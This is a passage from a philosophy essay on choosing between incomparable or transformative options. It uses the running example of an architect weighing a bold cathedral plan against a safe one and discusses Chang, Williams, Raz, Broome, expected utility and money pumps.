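It is also unclear what the architect would do differently if his plans were on a par. Chang holds that choosing either of two such options is justified, whereas a choice between incomparable ones can't be. But a rule that permits any unbeaten option allows either plan, whether the two are on a par or incomparable. Chang adds that when the reasons he has been given don't settle the choice, the architect can commit himself to one plan and so create a new reason to stay with it. In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), she describes such cases as leaving "a space for the exercise of active rational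 agency".

### Values formed in the work

So far the architect has judged both plans by values he already has. Bernard Williams questioned whether people can do this with the biggest choices in their lives. In *Moral Luck* (1976), he imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a tropical island because he hopes it will make him a great artist. The painter can't know in advance whether it will. Williams thinks only success can justify the choice, and even success may not justify it to the people the painter has wronged. If the painter turns out not to have a great gift, he was wrong to go, but if an accident on the way ends his career, nobody will ever know whether he was wrong.

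Expected utility can justify a gamble before anyone knows how it turns out. On Williams's view, however, two architects could choose the same bold plan at the same odds, and only the one who succeeded would turn out to be justified. Williams also thought that the painter can't be sure what standpoint he will later judge his life from, because the life he chooses will shape that standpoint.

The architect could therefore find that whichever plan he chooses, he will approve of it later. Perhaps years of work on the bold design would make him despise lesser churches, and years among grateful parishioners would make him love them. With the shell at 0 and the ideal at 1, his later scores for the compromise might be as follows:

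| Values he will have after choosing | Score of the compromise | Bold plan | Safe plan | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bold plan | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Bold |
| The safe plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Safe |

Consulting his future self won't help him, because he has two possible future selves and each would recommend the plan that produced it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* makes the point with a more everyday example, designing a vase. The designer cares about weight, cost, strength, size and perhaps fifty other things. Standard optimisation methods require a formula that combines all of these into one number before any vase exists. According to the commenter, designers don't know how they would trade strength against lightness until they can hold several good vases and compare them, so designing is partly an experiment to find out what they prefer.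 The commenter thinks a human life is far harder to score in advance than a vase.

This argument gives a strong reason not to ask for a score too early, but little reason not to compare. The designer learns the trade-offs by comparing vases, and has preferences by the end. The architect can't build several cathedrals, but he can visit churches like his compromise and see how he feels in them. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to find that the compromise is worth 0.2 or 0.8 to him. If he has to choose now, the safe plan averages 0.5 and the bold plan 0.4. If he visits first, he can choose the bold plan if the compromise is worth 0.2 and the safe plan if it is worth 0.8, which averages 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

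That calculation assumes that the visits reveal a preference he already has. Williams's painter has a harder problem because his new life will create the values by which he judges it. Still, people have preferences about which values to acquire. Another commenter in the same debate cites an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion rather than comfort. The architect may likewise want to become someone who can be happy with a useful church, or dread becoming one. He can include his later values in the outcomes, so that "a compromise he has come to love" and "a compromise he still regrets" are different outcomes.

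His present ideal may bias this judgement. The same commenter observes that an agent that cares about something will usually avoid changing itself in ways that would make it stop caring, because such a change looks bad by its present preferences. An architect devoted to his ideal could reject the safe plan for this reason, although he would later be glad of it. There is no obvious neutral way to decide whether his present or later values should count. He may also be unable to imagine his later values well enough to have a preference about them.

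### Having to choose anyway

Despite these arguments, the architect still has two sets of drawings and a waiting client. Whichever plan he builds, he will have chosen one lottery over the other. If he walks away, he will have chosen a third, in which the city may get no church. So it can seem that he had a preference all along and only refused to state it.

If a preference is only a disposition to choose, that is true by definition. It doesn't show that he judges one plan to be better, and people clearly sometimes choose without such a judgement. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. She names one, but we shouldn't conclude from this that she preferred that child.

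Chang thinks that justified choices need comparisons, but she agrees that making a choice doesn't show that the options were comparable in the respect that matters. She imagines the judge of a piano competition who can't compare two finalists, Anastice and Beatrice, in musical talent but must give one of them first prize. The judge might decide by the delightfulness of their phrasing, or choose Anastice because her uncle is paying for the event. Similarly, the architect could choose the bold plan because its drawings are finished, or because a coin landed heads.

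A choice that expresses a preference usually comes with other dispositions. An architect who prefers the bold plan would be upset if a clerk sent the masons the drawings for the safe one, and would pay something to have the mistake corrected. An architect who picked the bold plan by tossing a coin might not mind, and might build the safe plan instead. An observer who saw only the finished building couldn't tell the two architects apart, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed slightly.

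One drawback of choosing without a preference, though, is that it leaves people with little guidance. Raz thinks that when options are incomparable, reason determines which are eligible and the will picks one. An architect who asked for advice because he couldn't decide learns only that he may choose either plan, which he probably suspected. If the diocese asks why he chose the bold plan, he can explain what is good about it, but not why he chose it over the safe one.

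An incomplete ranking also makes choices less consistent over time. An architect who cannot rank two plans is open to the money pump, and even if no developer exploits him, he might switch between them every spring and leave the building unfinished.

John Broome suggests that choosing one plan is also a decision against every worse version of the other. Someone who has chosen the bold plan over the safe one can later accept a worse version of the safe plan only by repudiating the earlier choice. Broome doesn't think this is irrational, even if it leaves the person worse off, but endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling. A commenter in the debate about expected-utility agents goes further and argues that a person who cares about things besides the distant future can admit to being exploitable and reply, "I still want to behave that way". An architect who values how he works can coherently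 give that reply, but the diocese that pays for the abandoned walls needn't accept it.

Other people also lose the ability to predict what he will do. Suppose the diocese sees him choose the bold plan at a 40% chance of success. If he chose it because he prefers it, the diocese can infer he would choose it at 50% too. If he has no preference anywhere between 20% and 80% and simply picked, he might choose the safe plan next time at 50% or even 70%. He can solve part of this problem by signing a contract for the bold plan. The diocese then knows what to expect from this building, but still can't predict how he would choose on the next one.
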